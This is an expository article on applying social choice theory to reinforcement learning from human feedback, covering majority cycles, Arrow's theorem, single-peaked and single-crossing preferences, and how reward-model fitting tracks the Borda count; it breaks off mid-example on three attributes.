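# Splitting human feedback by attribute or rater group to make majority aggregation consistent

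## When does majority voting give a consistent ranking?

Developers of AI language models use human judgments to shape what the models write. They show a person, called a rater, a prompt and two possible responses, and ask which response is better. They repeat this many thousands of times with many raters. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) noted that it had become the leading companies' main way of making models follow instructions and avoid harm.

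Developers use raters' choices to train a reward model, which gives every response a numerical score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe the usual method in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Developers assume that the chance of a rater preferring response y to response y′ is σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where r is the score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). This formula predicts an even split when the scores are equal, and predicts that about 88% of raters will choose a response that scores 2 points higher. Developers adjust the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Then they train the language model to write responses with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

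The formula gives each response one score, which is the same for every rater. If raters agree except for occasional mistakes, this causes no problem, and fitting the scores is ordinary statistical estimation. If they want different things, a single score has to represent conflicting judgments, and the developer is running an election with raters as voters and responses as candidates. Halpern and colleagues report that some developers do this explicitly by taking a majority vote on each pair of responses and training on the result. Others train on the raw choices, and the fitting then implicitly applies a voting rule related to the Borda count, a points system.

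### A cycle from three sensible raters

Majority voting is the obvious way to settle a disagreement over two responses, but with three it can fail to give a consistent ranking. Suppose a user asks how to treat a mild fever. The model offers two sentences (A), a paragraph (B), and a full page (C), and three raters rank them.

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B | C |
| Middle | B | C | A |
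| Worst | C | A | B |

Majority voting can give an inconsistent ranking even when each rater's own ranking is consistent. Suppose three raters compare a short answer (A), a paragraph (B) and a full page (C). Ana prefers shorter answers, so she ranks them A, B, C. Ben likes the paragraph best and would rather read too much than too little, so he ranks them B, C, A. Cleo ranks them C, A, B, finding the paragraph neither thorough nor quick. Ana and Cleo outvote Ben to put A above B, Ana and Ben outvote Cleo to put B above C, and Ben and Cleo outvote Ana to put C above A. This is a majority cycle, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. No response here is a Condorcet winner, meaning one that beats each of the others in a vote between the two.

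The cycle can also occur with more than three people. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) has the same example with three types of rater instead of three individuals, and the cycle appears whenever each type makes up less than half of the population.

A reward model cannot reproduce a cycle, because no three numbers satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). Its scores therefore contradict at least one majority, and which one depends on the method. Conitzer and colleagues give a case with 23 voters in which A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. The Borda count puts C first. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, elects A. Ranked pairs, which discards the narrowest majority, elects B.

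### Arrow's theorem and the condition to give up

One might hope for a cleverer rule that avoids the problem. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that there is none, given some conditions that look mild. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five, which in the present setting come to this:

- Every profile is allowed. A profile is the full collection of the raters' rankings, and the rule has to work for any profile at all.
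- If every rater prefers one response to another, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective order of two responses depends only on how raters order those two. This is independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- There is no dictator, a rater whose strict preferences always become the collective ones.
- The result is transitive: a ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.

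With three or more responses and at least two raters, no aggregation rule meets all five conditions. When every profile is allowed, majority voting satisfies unanimity and independence and has no dictator. It fails only transitivity, and only on some profiles. Three raters with strict rankings of three responses can form 216 different profiles, and 12 of those produce a cycle.

One possible way around this is to drop the requirement that the rule handle every profile. Arrow imposed it because a rule chosen before anyone knows the voters' tastes must work for any tastes they might have. Sometimes, though, we know something about those tastes in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of selfish people dividing a pie, each caring only about the size of his own slice. A rule for them need not handle someone who wants less pie. A limited set of profiles like this is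 called a restricted domain, and on a suitable one, majority voting can satisfy Arrow's other four conditions.

Arguments that apply Arrow's theorem to AI training tend to pass quickly over the condition that every profile be allowed. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, concluded from the theorem that no unique voting protocol can align AI systems through a democratic process, but his list of Arrow's axioms omits this condition, and the conclusion does not follow without it. AI training also differs from an election in other ways. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, point out that an election has a fixed list of candidates whom every voter can rank, while a rater sees a few pairs from an endless supply of possible responses, and the output is a score for any response, including ones that nobody has rated. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social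 Choice* (2026) accordingly treats Arrow-style results as suggestive rather than decisive for this kind of training.

### Three kinds of structure

The best-known restricted domain consists of single-peaked profiles. A profile is single-peaked if the responses can be arranged on one line so that each rater likes them less the further they lie from that rater's favourite in either direction. Length is a natural way to order the responses. In the example above, Ana's and Ben's rankings fit this order, but Cleo's does not, because she puts both the shortest and the longest answer above the paragraph. If she instead ranked C first, B second and A last, B would beat both A and C by two votes to one, and C would beat A by the same margin. The majority ranking would then be B, C, A, with no cycle.

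With three responses, a profile is single-peaked exactly when there is a response that no rater puts last. If B is that response, the line with B in the middle works, because every rater prefers B to at least one of its neighbours and so no rater's ranking dips there. Conversely, if a line makes the profile single-peaked, no rater puts its middle response last. In the original cycle, A, B and C each come last once, so no order of the three makes the profile single-peaked.

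With longer lists, every set of three must pass this test, but passing does not guarantee that all the items fit on one line. Suppose one rater ranks the items W, X, Y, Z and another ranks them Z, X, Y, W. Each rater's last choice must be at an end of the line, so W and Z are the ends. The first ranking then requires X to be closer to W than Y is, while the second requires X to be closer to Z than Y is, so no line fits both. The example comes from *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, a survey of the field by Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022).

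A profile is single-crossing if the raters, rather than the responses, can be placed on a line so that, for any two responses, the preference switches at most once along it. For example, suppose three raters of the three fever answers are ordered by how much they value detail over ease of reading. Ana, who values detail least, ranks them A, B, C. Cleo, with her original tastes, ranks them C, A, B. Emil, who values detail most, ranks them C, B, A. The preference between A and B switches after Cleo, and the preference between C and either of the others switches after Ana. The majority ranking is C, A, B, the same as Cleo's. With an odd number of raters, the majority ranking always matches the middle rater's, because for any two responses, everyone on at least one side of her shares her preference, and together with her they form a majority.

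This profile is not single-peaked, because each of the three answers comes last once. The ranking that created a cycle when combined with Ana's and Ben's creates none when combined with Ana's and Emil's. Structure is a property of the whole profile, so it makes little sense to blame a cycle on one person's ranking.

A profile is group-separable if every set of two or more responses can be divided into two parts such that every rater places one part entirely above the other, though raters may differ over which part goes on top. Suppose a sensitive question has three possible responses, which are P, an answer in prose; L, the same answer as a bulleted list; and R, a refusal. Two raters rank them P, L, R; one ranks them L, P, R; one ranks them R, P, L; and one ranks them R, L, P. Every rater keeps the two answers together as a block, so the vote splits into a decision on whether to answer (three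 to two in favour) and a decision on format (three to two for prose). The majority ranking is P, L, R. With three responses, the condition holds when at least one response is never ranked in the middle. Here that response is R, so a rater who ranked them P, R, L, preferring a refusal to a bulleted list, would break the condition.

### Black's result, Sen's condition and the odd number

In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that if the profile is single-peaked and the number of raters is odd, majority voting produces a transitive ranking. The top response is the favourite of the median rater, the one in the middle when raters are ordered by their favourites. It beats any response to its right because the median rater and everyone whose favourite lies further left prefer it, and they are more than half of the raters. The same argument applies to responses on its left. Removing the winner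 and repeating the argument with the remaining responses gives the full ranking.

Amartya Sen found a much more general condition in 1966, called value restriction. Among any three responses, there must be one that no rater ranks first of the three, one that no rater ranks second, or one that no rater ranks last. Single-peaked profiles satisfy this because one of the three is never last, and group-separable profiles because one is never second. Single-crossing profiles satisfy it as well. Elkind and colleagues prove that a profile is value-restricted if and only if no three raters and three responses in it reproduce the pattern of Ana, Ben and Cleo.

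The proof that this rules out cycles uses the fact that any two majorities of the same raters share at least one member. Suppose a majority prefers A to B and a majority prefers B to C. Some rater belongs to both and ranks the options A, B, C. If a majority also prefers C to A, then by the same reasoning some rater ranks them B, C, A and another ranks them C, A, B. A cycle therefore requires all three rankings to be present, which is the combination the condition forbids.

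However, the trio can be present without a cycle. If two more raters with Cleo's ranking join the original three, the majority ranking is C, A, B. Sen's condition is the weakest possible only in the sense that a fixed list of rankings must satisfy it if majority voting is to be transitive for every combination of rankings raters might hold from that list.

Such lists are short. With three responses, a safe list can contain at most four of the six possible rankings. With six responses, it can contain at most 45 of 720. Single-peakedness on a given line permits 32 rankings of six responses, and single-crossing permits 16. Karpov, Markström and colleagues (2026), in *Improved lower bounds for the maximum size of Condorcet domains*, used a supercomputer to search for larger safe lists and raised the best known growth rate to about 2.198ⁿ for n responses. The number of possible rankings grows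 far faster, so a condition that seems natural for three responses is a strong assumption for thirty.

The odd number of raters matters because an even number can produce ties. If two raters rank B, A, C and two rank C, B, A, the rankings are single-peaked with B in the middle. All four raters prefer B to A, but A ties with C and C ties with B. No ranking fits these results, even one that allows ties, although there is no cycle of strict majorities and both B and C are unbeaten. A developer can avoid this problem by using an odd number of raters.

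A less obvious assumption is that the same raters vote on every pair. In practice, as Dai and Fleisig stress, each rater judges only a small part of the material. This can create a cycle even in the version of the fever example without one, where Cleo ranks C, B, A. If Ana compares only A with B, Ben only B with C, and Cleo only C with A, the recorded labels are A over B, B over C and C over A. These labels form a cycle, although the group's majority preferences do not. More raters per pair would make such cycles rarer, but a cycle in a dataset does not by itself prove that the raters' majority preferences contain one.

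### A winner, a ranking and honest answers

A Condorcet winner is the weakest of three guarantees that structure might provide, and people often confuse them. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo, whose rankings are in the table, all like a fourth response X best. X beats every other response, but the cycle among A, B and C remains. That may be good enough if the only task is to choose one response from a fixed menu. A reward model also has to order the other responses, and if X is removed, there is no winner. Some domains guarantee only a winner. Gabrielle Demange showed in 1982 that an odd number of raters always has a Condorcet winner when the responses lie on a branching tree and each rater's preferences fall along the branches away from their favourite, but only an unbranched line guarantees a transitive ranking.

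Resistance to strategic answers is a separate property from consistency. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if every profile is allowed and three or more candidates can win, any rule that always picks a single winner either has a dictator or sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting. Choosing the median favourite avoids both problems when preferences are single-peaked along a known line. A rater whose favourite lies to the left of the median can shift the outcome only by claiming a favourite to the right of it, which moves the result further from her real favourite.

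The protection holds only if the false reports also fit the line. Suppose Cleo's true ranking is C, B, A, so that B wins. If she reports C, A, B instead, she recreates the original cycle. If the developer's method for breaking cycles then picks C, she gets her first choice by lying.

Researchers disagree about how much strategic answering matters for AI training. Dai and Fleisig consider it less pressing when there are very many alternatives and the output is a score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* treats it as a real weakness, because contributors who understand the aggregation rule could shape the outcome through their labels and their choice of comparisons. The two views probably concern different raters. Someone who labels a few dozen random pairs has little influence, much less than an organised group that can pick its comparisons.

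### Finding structure or producing it

A developer can test whether the data fall within a restricted domain. Elkind and colleagues describe a test for single-peakedness that takes complete rankings and runs in time proportional to the number of raters times the number of responses. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) uses such tests in a routine for comparing AI models, with performance metrics as the voters. The routine first checks whether the rankings meet a structural condition such as single-peakedness. If they don't, it checks whether the majority ranking is still transitive, and then whether one model beats all the others (a Condorcet winner). If none does, it keeps the smallest group of models whose members all beat every model outside it. On OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning tasks, only 4 of 80 datasets met one of the structural conditions, but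 40 gave a consistent ranking and another 21 had a Condorcet winner. The structural tests are harder to apply to human feedback, because scattered pairwise choices seldom add up to the complete rankings they require.

The alternative is to collect feedback in a way that produces the structure. Overall preference, a rater's judgment of which response is better all things considered, is poorly suited to this because responses differ in accuracy, tone and length all at once, and two dimensions are already enough for a cycle. Elkind and colleagues place three voters and three options on a plane, let each voter prefer whatever lies closer, and obtain Condorcet's pattern. A developer may therefore ask about one attribute at a time. Raters who cannot agree on whether the paragraph or the page better answers the fever question may agree on which is more complete and which is quicker to read. Feedback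 of this kind already exists, with separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness, humour and toxicity. To combine the ratings into a single score, someone has to choose weights, which set how much each attribute counts.

Alternatively, the developer may split the raters into groups whose members want similar things. Readers who like brevity could form one group and readers who like thoroughness another, each with preferences orderly enough for majority voting to give a consistent ranking. If both groups must share one model, the disagreement between Ana and Cleo becomes a question of how much weight to give each group.

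## How often do majority cycles occur in feedback on AI responses, and what does reward training do with them?

Three raters who ranked three responses at random would produce a majority cycle 5.6% of the time (12 of 216 possible profiles). With more raters, the rate rises to only about 8.8%. If the three majority votes were independent coin flips, they would form a cycle 25% of the time (2 of 8 outcomes). The rate for raters is lower because each rater's own ranking is consistent, so anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. In a very large group, the three majority margins behave like normally distributed variables with a correlation of −1/3 between any two of them, and the chance of a cycle is 1/4 − (3/2π)·arcsin(1/3).

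Longer lists contain more sets of three, so they offer more chances for a cycle. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, estimated by simulation that five raters who rank four items at random produce at least one cycle 21.1% of the time. Checking sets of three is enough to detect any cycle, because without ties every longer cycle contains a cycle of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one.

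### When a cycle is nearly certain

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a majority cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. With at least three raters and n responses, the probability of a cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants.

Dividing the responses into separate sets of three shows why. With random rankings, the results in one set are independent of the results in the others, and three raters produce no cycle in a given set with probability 17/18. Thirty responses make ten sets, so the probability of no cycle in any of the ten is (17/18)¹⁰, or about 56%. The chance of a cycle somewhere among the thirty responses is therefore at least about 44%. With 100 responses it is at least about 85%, and with 300 it is over 99%.

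The theorem is about whether the list contains any cycle. With three raters, the share of sets of three responses that form a cycle stays at 5.6%, however long the list is. A Condorcet winner also becomes rare as the list grows, though more slowly than a list without cycles. Liu and colleagues show that its probability falls roughly as 1/√n with three raters, and that the rate approaches 1/n with larger panels.

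Random rankings describe people poorly, so Liu and colleagues extend the result to the Luce model, in which each response has a positive weight. A rater builds a ranking from the top down, choosing each response from those remaining with probability proportional to its weight. Responses with larger weights therefore tend to rank near the top. The theorem still holds if all the weights lie between two fixed positive limits.

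Real raters may not fit this model. It makes every ranking possible, so it excludes restricted domains such as single-peaked preferences, under which an odd number of raters never produces a cycle, however many responses they rank. The model also assumes that every rater draws from the same distribution, so it leaves out lasting differences of taste. And because the weights have fixed limits, adding responses crowds them into the same range of quality and makes many of them nearly equal. The model therefore doesn't describe cases where one answer is correct and several others are wrong.

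The Luce model also limits what the theorem can tell us about reward models, because developers assume the same model when they fit one. In it, the chance that a rater prefers y to y′ is λ/(λ + λ′), where λ and λ′ are the weights of the two responses, and the reward is r = log λ. The full population therefore has no cycle, and one score per response describes its pairwise preferences perfectly. The cycles in the theorem come from asking only a few people. If the weights differ, adding raters to a fixed set of responses makes the cycles disappear. Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models will, with high probability, fail to capture human preferences accurately, but their theorem supports this only for the votes of a panel that is small compared with the number of responses.

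Other assumptions give different results. *Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025) covers 480 artificial elections, each with 100 candidates and 100 voters, generated from a range of statistical models. Of these, 264 (55%) had a Condorcet winner, and elections where voters mostly agreed tended to have one. How often cycles occur in AI feedback therefore has to be measured.

### Counts from real raters

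Counting cycles requires several people who each rank at least three responses to the same prompt. One such dataset comes from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that writes statements meant to express a small group's common ground. According to PrefLib, a public library of voting data, groups of five participants gave their opinions on a topic, a language model wrote four statements summarizing them, and the participants ranked the statements. The researchers chose the winner by Schulze's method, which picks the Condorcet winner if there is one and still gives a result if there is a cycle.

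The collection holds 2,710 of these small elections. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, fitted reward models to it with a method that discards some majority preferences whenever they form a cycle, but they do not report how often that happened. The simulation by Zhu and colleagues also had five raters and four items, and at the rate it found, random rankings would have produced a cycle in about 570 of the elections. The true number could be far lower if participants agreed on which statements were better. But all four statements summarised the same opinions, so participants may have found them hard to tell apart. The rankings are public, so the cycles would be easy to count directly.

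*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) uses the CoVal data, which can also be checked for majority cycles because several raters rank the same four AI responses to a prompt that raises an ethical question. In 175 of the 319 elections, every rater approved of at least one response. That suggests some common ground, but raters who approve of the same responses can still rank them in ways that produce a majority cycle.

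Zhu and colleagues measured cycle rates, though for images. They had ten professional designers, in two panels of five, rank four AI-generated graphic designs per prompt. The designers judged overall preference for some prompts and a single criterion, such as typography or colour harmony, for others, with 80 prompts for each. For comparison, the researchers drew samples of the same size from existing rankings of sushi, films and AI-generated pictures.

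| What people ranked | Share of cases with a cycle |
|---|---|
| Random rankings | 21.1% |
| Graphic designs, overall preference | 15.0% |
| Films | 14.6% |
| Graphic designs, single criteria | 6.2% to 15.0% |
| Sushi | 10.7% |
| AI-generated pictures | 6.0% |

All of these rates are below the random rate but well above zero. They also give slight support to collecting feedback by attribute. With all prompts pooled, designers' judgments formed a cycle in 24 of 160 cases (15%) when they judged overall preference and in 60 of 560 (10.7%) when they judged a single criterion. The difference could be due to chance, and the designers saw different prompts for each criterion.

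Zhu and colleagues read the low rates as evidence that the designers shared a weak common ranking, with individual noise on top, rather than belonging to factions with conflicting tastes. That conclusion is too strong. Three factions can produce a cycle, as in Condorcet's example, but two factions with opposite rankings cannot, because the larger one wins every vote. A panel split almost evenly between two such factions could therefore also have a low cycle rate.

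Political elections have even fewer problems with cycles. *BallotRank* (2026) found a Condorcet winner in 536 of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States and in 1,056 of 1,070 local council elections in Scotland. However, only 73.6% of 22,309 polls on a free online voting service had one, though some of the others may have had ties instead of cycles. Panels of three or five raters probably resemble informal polls more than public elections, where thousands of votes average out individual quirks. Cycles are also common when evaluation metrics replace voters. Gordienko and colleagues found at least one in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models.

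### Why most feedback data cannot reveal a cycle

Datasets with several rankings per prompt are unusual. *Whose Gold?* (2026), a study of disagreement between groups of raters, lists some of the obstacles. PRISM, a collection of conversations with people from many countries, has one participant per conversation, so no two people judge the same responses. HelpSteer2 has scores for several attributes of each response, but they are averaged across raters, with no record of who gave which score. MultiPref has four judgments for each of 10,461 pairs, two from crowdworkers and two from experts. These show how divided raters are over a pair, but a cycle requires three linked pairs.

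A second label per pair roughly doubles the cost, so commercial developers have a financial reason to collect only one. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI's description of its procedure, in which a labeler ranked four to nine responses to a prompt. One person's ranking contains no cycle, and it doesn't show what a majority would have preferred.

Cycles among labels from different people can arise without a majority cycle and are nearly useless as evidence of one. If raters have no real preference among three responses and choose at random, three labels, one for each pair, form a cycle 25% of the time. Now suppose the population is divided equally among the rankings of Ana, Ben and Cleo from the fever example, so that two-thirds of raters support each step of a true majority cycle. The three labels then reproduce that cycle with probability (2/3)³,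 or 8/27, and form the reverse cycle with probability 1/27, for a total of 33%. Even if every prompt in a dataset had such a majority cycle, the share of cycles in the labels would be only eight percentage points higher than if raters chose at random.

### Fitted scores follow the Borda count

Reward training produces scores whether or not the majorities form a cycle. It usually fits them with the Bradley–Terry model, σ(r(y) − r(y′)). Halpern and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, the fitted scores rank responses by their Borda count. In a Borda count with three responses, each rater gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and none to their third. A response's total equals the number of comparisons it wins when every rater compares it with every alternative.

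The ideal conditions are that the developer knows P(y ≻ z), the share of raters who prefer y to z, for every pair; that all pairs carry equal weight; and that each response can have any score. Fitting then minimises the sum of −P(y ≻ z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)) over all pairs, taken in both orders. If the minimum occurs at finite scores, the derivative with respect to each score is zero there. This gives, for every response y,

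Σ_z σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ_z P(y ≻ z).

The left side is the number of wins per rater that the scores predict for y, and the right side is the number it actually gets. The equation still holds if we add half a win to each side for comparing y with itself. Define f(t) as the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all responses z. This function increases with t, and f(r(y)) equals the Borda count of y, apart from a constant scale and the extra half-win, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

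In the original fever example, each of the three answers wins three of its six comparisons, so all three get the same score. The reward model therefore predicts an even split on every pair, although the real split is two to one. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues point out in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) that random variation in training would then push one score slightly above the others, and the language model would learn to favour that answer for no good reason.

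When majorities are uneven, Borda can contradict more of them than necessary. In the earlier example with 23 voters, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the totals are 25 wins for C, 24 for B and 20 for A. The fitted scores therefore rank the candidates C, B, A, which contradicts two of the three majorities, while the ranking B, C, A would contradict only one.

### Red, green and blue

Borda can contradict a majority even when there is no cycle. Maura-Rivero and colleagues use an example in which five people rank three colours. Two rank red first, green second and blue last, and the other three rank blue first, red second and green last. Blue is the first choice of a majority, so it beats each of the other colours by three to two and is the Condorcet winner. But red wins the Borda count with 7 points, against 6 for blue and 2 for green.

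This profile is single-peaked on the line blue, red, green, so Black's theorem applies. The median person's favourite is blue, and the majority ranking is blue, red, green. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the same votes ranks red first, with scores of 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green.

| Comparison | Share of people who agree | Share the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| Blue over red | 60% | 42% |
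| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |

The scores match each colour's total number of wins, but they rank red above blue even though a majority prefers blue. The unanimous preference for red over green raises red's score, although it has no bearing on whether people prefer red to blue. Without green, the fitted scores would put blue first.

A restricted domain therefore makes majority voting consistent, but the usual training loss does not follow majority votes. A developer who makes feedback single-peaked removes the cycles but does not ensure that training picks the majority's choice. Borda gives a consistent ranking even without the restriction, since point totals cannot form a cycle.

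The result also depends on which responses the developer compares. If the developer draws both responses in each pair at random from a pool, red overtakes blue once green makes up more than a fifth of the pool. Halpern and colleagues note that language models often produce many near-copies of the same answer, so the mix of responses in the pool may be accidental. Training can then magnify a small difference in scores. With a weak penalty for drifting from the original model, the gap of 0.31 between red and blue could multiply the odds of red against blue by 20 or more.

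Some people would defend the choice of red because nobody ranks it last, while two of the five rank blue last. Borda tends to favour such compromises over responses that divide people. Halpern and colleagues report the standard complaint that Borda rewards bland responses over distinctive ones. Either view is reasonable, but a developer who chose a loss function for convenience has not deliberately chosen between them.

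### Majority labels and single labels

A developer with several labels per pair can change the outcome by taking a majority vote on each pair and training only on the winner. Every share P(y ≻ z) then becomes 0 or 1, and the sum on the right side of the equation becomes the number of majority contests that y wins. Ranking responses by this number is the Copeland rule. Xiao and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry loss follows this rule when each pair has one majority label. Blue wins two contests, red one and green none, so the scores now agree with the majority ranking. They agree whenever majorities produce a strict ranking, because the best of n responses wins n − 1 contests, the next n − 2, and so on, so a restricted domain does help training with these labels.

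If one response wins all its contests, the fit keeps improving as its score rises, so the equation has no finite solution. A small penalty on large scores fixes this. It adds a term to the equation that also increases with the score, so the argument still holds and the order is still Copeland's.

The rule also discards the size of each majority, so a 51 to 49 win counts as much as a 100 to 0 win. In the example with 23 voters, each candidate wins one contest, so all three tie, even though C's victory over A is much larger than the other two. These results also assume that each response can have its own score. Nasipuri and colleagues explain that if the score has to be a linear function of a response's features, the fitted reward can contradict even a preference that all raters share.

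Xiao and colleagues use a related argument to explain why ordinary training works well in practice. They assume that every pair of responses has exactly one label, so the shares are again 0 or 1 and the Borda and Copeland counts are the same. If the labels contain a Condorcet winner, training gives it the highest score, and if they form a complete ranking, training recovers it.

The theorem is correct, but the majority for each pair here is just one person. Suppose that for each pair of colours, a developer asks one randomly chosen member of the group of five. Blue wins both its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. Red always beats green, so it wins both its comparisons whenever it beats blue, which happens 40% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle. Red is therefore the most likely winner, although most of the group put blue first. When a single person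 ranks all the responses to a prompt, training is meant to reproduce that person's ranking, which makes that person something like Arrow's dictator for that prompt.

A reward model also learns from many prompts at once. If thousands of similar prompts each have one label from a different person, the model cannot fit every label separately. It will probably learn roughly what share of people is on each side, which leads again to the Borda count. The result for single labels is most relevant when the model can treat each prompt separately, which developers don't want in a model that has to judge new responses.

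### Losses that follow majorities

A developer can also keep the individual labels and change the loss. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) proposes two such losses. One approximates the Kemeny rule, which chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual judgments. In the colour example, the ranking blue, red, green contradicts four judgments, because two people prefer red to blue and two prefer green to blue. The ranking red, blue, green contradicts five. For a label that prefers y to z, the loss is σ(−(r(y) − r(z))/τ), where τ is a small positive number. This is close to 0 when the scores agree with the label and close to 1 when they do not, so the total loss approximates the number of contradicted labels.

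The other loss is meant to implement the Copeland rule. It rewards the scores for agreeing with a label, but the reward soon levels off as the gap between the scores grows, and a small penalty keeps the gap finite. An and colleagues prove that, for a single pair, the best gap gives the higher score to the response most raters prefer. But the Bradley–Terry loss also does this for a single pair, and the problem with Borda arises only when the scores have to fit several pairs at once. With several pairs and a very small penalty, their loss selects the ranking that overrides the smallest total of majority margins, which is again the Kemeny rule. Copeland and Kemeny agree when majorities form a strict ranking, so the difference matters only if there is a cycle.

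Levelling off stops red's large victory over green from outweighing its narrow defeat by blue. It also makes training harder, because when the scores for a pair are badly wrong, the pair produces almost no signal to correct them. An and colleagues tested their losses in controlled experiments on synthetic data, which don't show how well the losses work on noisy human feedback.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing scores entirely with maximal lotteries, in which the language model chooses its response at random, using probabilities that no other set of probabilities would beat in a majority comparison. The model always answers blue in the colour example. In the fever example, where the majorities form a cycle, it gives each of the three answers a third of the time. Nash learning from human feedback approximates this by training a model to produce responses that raters would prefer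 to a competing model's. Liu and colleagues show that, without ties, the result is a single fixed response exactly when there is a Condorcet winner.

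## Does majority voting work when raters differ only in how they weigh shared attributes?

Rating responses by attribute should help most when raters agree on how each response scores on each attribute and differ only in how much each attribute matters to them. Suppose every rater accepts the same scores for a response, such as 9 out of 10 for completeness and 2 for brevity. Each rater multiplies the scores by their own weights, adds the results and prefers the response with the higher total. Real raters may not agree on the scores, but if majority preferences can form a cycle even when raters do agree, attribute ratings alone cannot prevent cycles.

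Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) call this set-up linear social choice in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. In their model, each response has numerical features, and each rater has a personal weight for each feature. A feature can be a readable attribute or one of the internal numbers from which a reward model computes its score. They note that the majority preferences need not form a consistent ranking. However, the majority preferences are always consistent when the number of raters is odd and there are two attributes, both of which everyone wants more of.

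### Two attributes put the raters in order

Only the ratio between a rater's two weights affects the ranking, so we can rescale them to add up to 1. Let w be the weight on the first attribute and 1 − w the weight on the second. A response y with scores y₁ and y₂ then gets a total of w·y₁ + (1 − w)·y₂, and its lead over another response z is

(y₂ − z₂) + w·[(y₁ − z₁) − (y₂ − z₂)].

The scores are the same for everyone, so raters differ only in w. The lead is a straight line in w, so it crosses zero at most once. If we order the raters by w, the preference between any two responses therefore switches at most once. This makes the profile single-crossing, and with an odd number of raters, the majority ranking is that of the rater with the median weight. Elkind and colleagues credit this last step to Paul Rothstein, who proved it in 1991 as the representative voter theorem.

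For example, suppose a user asks how mortgages work, and the model offers a full page (A), a paragraph (B) and two sentences (C). Their scores for completeness and brevity are (9, 2), (6, 6) and (1, 9).

| Rater's weight on completeness | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.6 | 6.0 | 2.6 | A, B, C |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 5.0 | B, A, C |
| 0.2 | 3.4 | 6.0 | 7.4 | C, B, A |

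B beats A, B beats C and A beats C, each by two votes to one. The majority ranking is B, A, C, the same as the middle rater's. It holds as long as the median weight is between 7/15 (0.47), where A overtakes C, and 4/7 (0.57), where A overtakes B. The other two raters' weights could move to 1 and 0 without changing the majority ranking.

This profile is also single-peaked, but the argument doesn't depend on that. If the paragraph were poor and scored (4, 4), each response would come last for one rater, so the profile would no longer be single-peaked. The majority ranking would still match the middle rater's ranking of A, C, B.

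The result holds for any number of responses, including unrated ones. If the median weight is 0.5, the reward function 0.5·y₁ + 0.5·y₂ agrees with the majority on every pair of responses. Raters gain nothing by exaggerating their weights, for the same reason that they gain nothing by misreporting their favourite when preferences are single-peaked and the median favourite wins. With an even number of raters, a strict majority exists only when the two middle raters agree, so there can be ties but no cycles.

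### Ordinary training can miss the median weight

Standard reward training doesn't necessarily find the median weight. The red, green and blue example from the previous section shows this if we give each colour two attribute scores: (5, 5) for red, (4, 4) for green and (9, 0) for blue. Three raters put a weight of 0.7 on the first attribute and rank blue, red, green. The other two put 0.2 on it and rank red, green, blue, so the votes are the same as before. The median weight is 0.7, so the majority ranking starts with blue.

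Suppose the developer now uses the Bradley–Terry loss to fit a reward that is a weighted sum of the two attributes. Two weights are enough to reproduce the earlier scores (1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green), so red again ranks first. The fit puts about 0.53 of the total weight on the first attribute. This is between the raters' mean (0.5) and median (0.7), and just below 5/9, above which blue would score higher than red.

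Ge and colleagues prove more generally that, for weighted sums, fitting with Bradley–Terry or many other convex losses can miss the majority ranking even when some set of weights would reproduce it exactly. The median weight avoids this failure when there are two attributes. It also agrees with every unanimous preference, which a fitted linear reward may not. To use it, a developer would have to estimate each rater's weights instead of pooling the raters' choices.

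Economists have ordered voters in the same way. In a common model of taxation, which Elkind and colleagues describe, if a voter prefers a higher tax rate to a lower one, all poorer voters do too, because they gain more from redistribution. Voters are then ordered by income, as raters are here by weight. Several versions of this idea appeared separately, and Gans and Smart (1996), in *Majority voting with single-crossing preferences*, showed that each either implies an ordinal single-crossing condition or is equivalent to it.

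### Three attributes are enough for a cycle

The guarantee no longer holds with a third attribute. Suppose a user asks for help writing to a neighbour about noise, and everyone agrees on the scores of three drafts.

| | Completeness | Warmth | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

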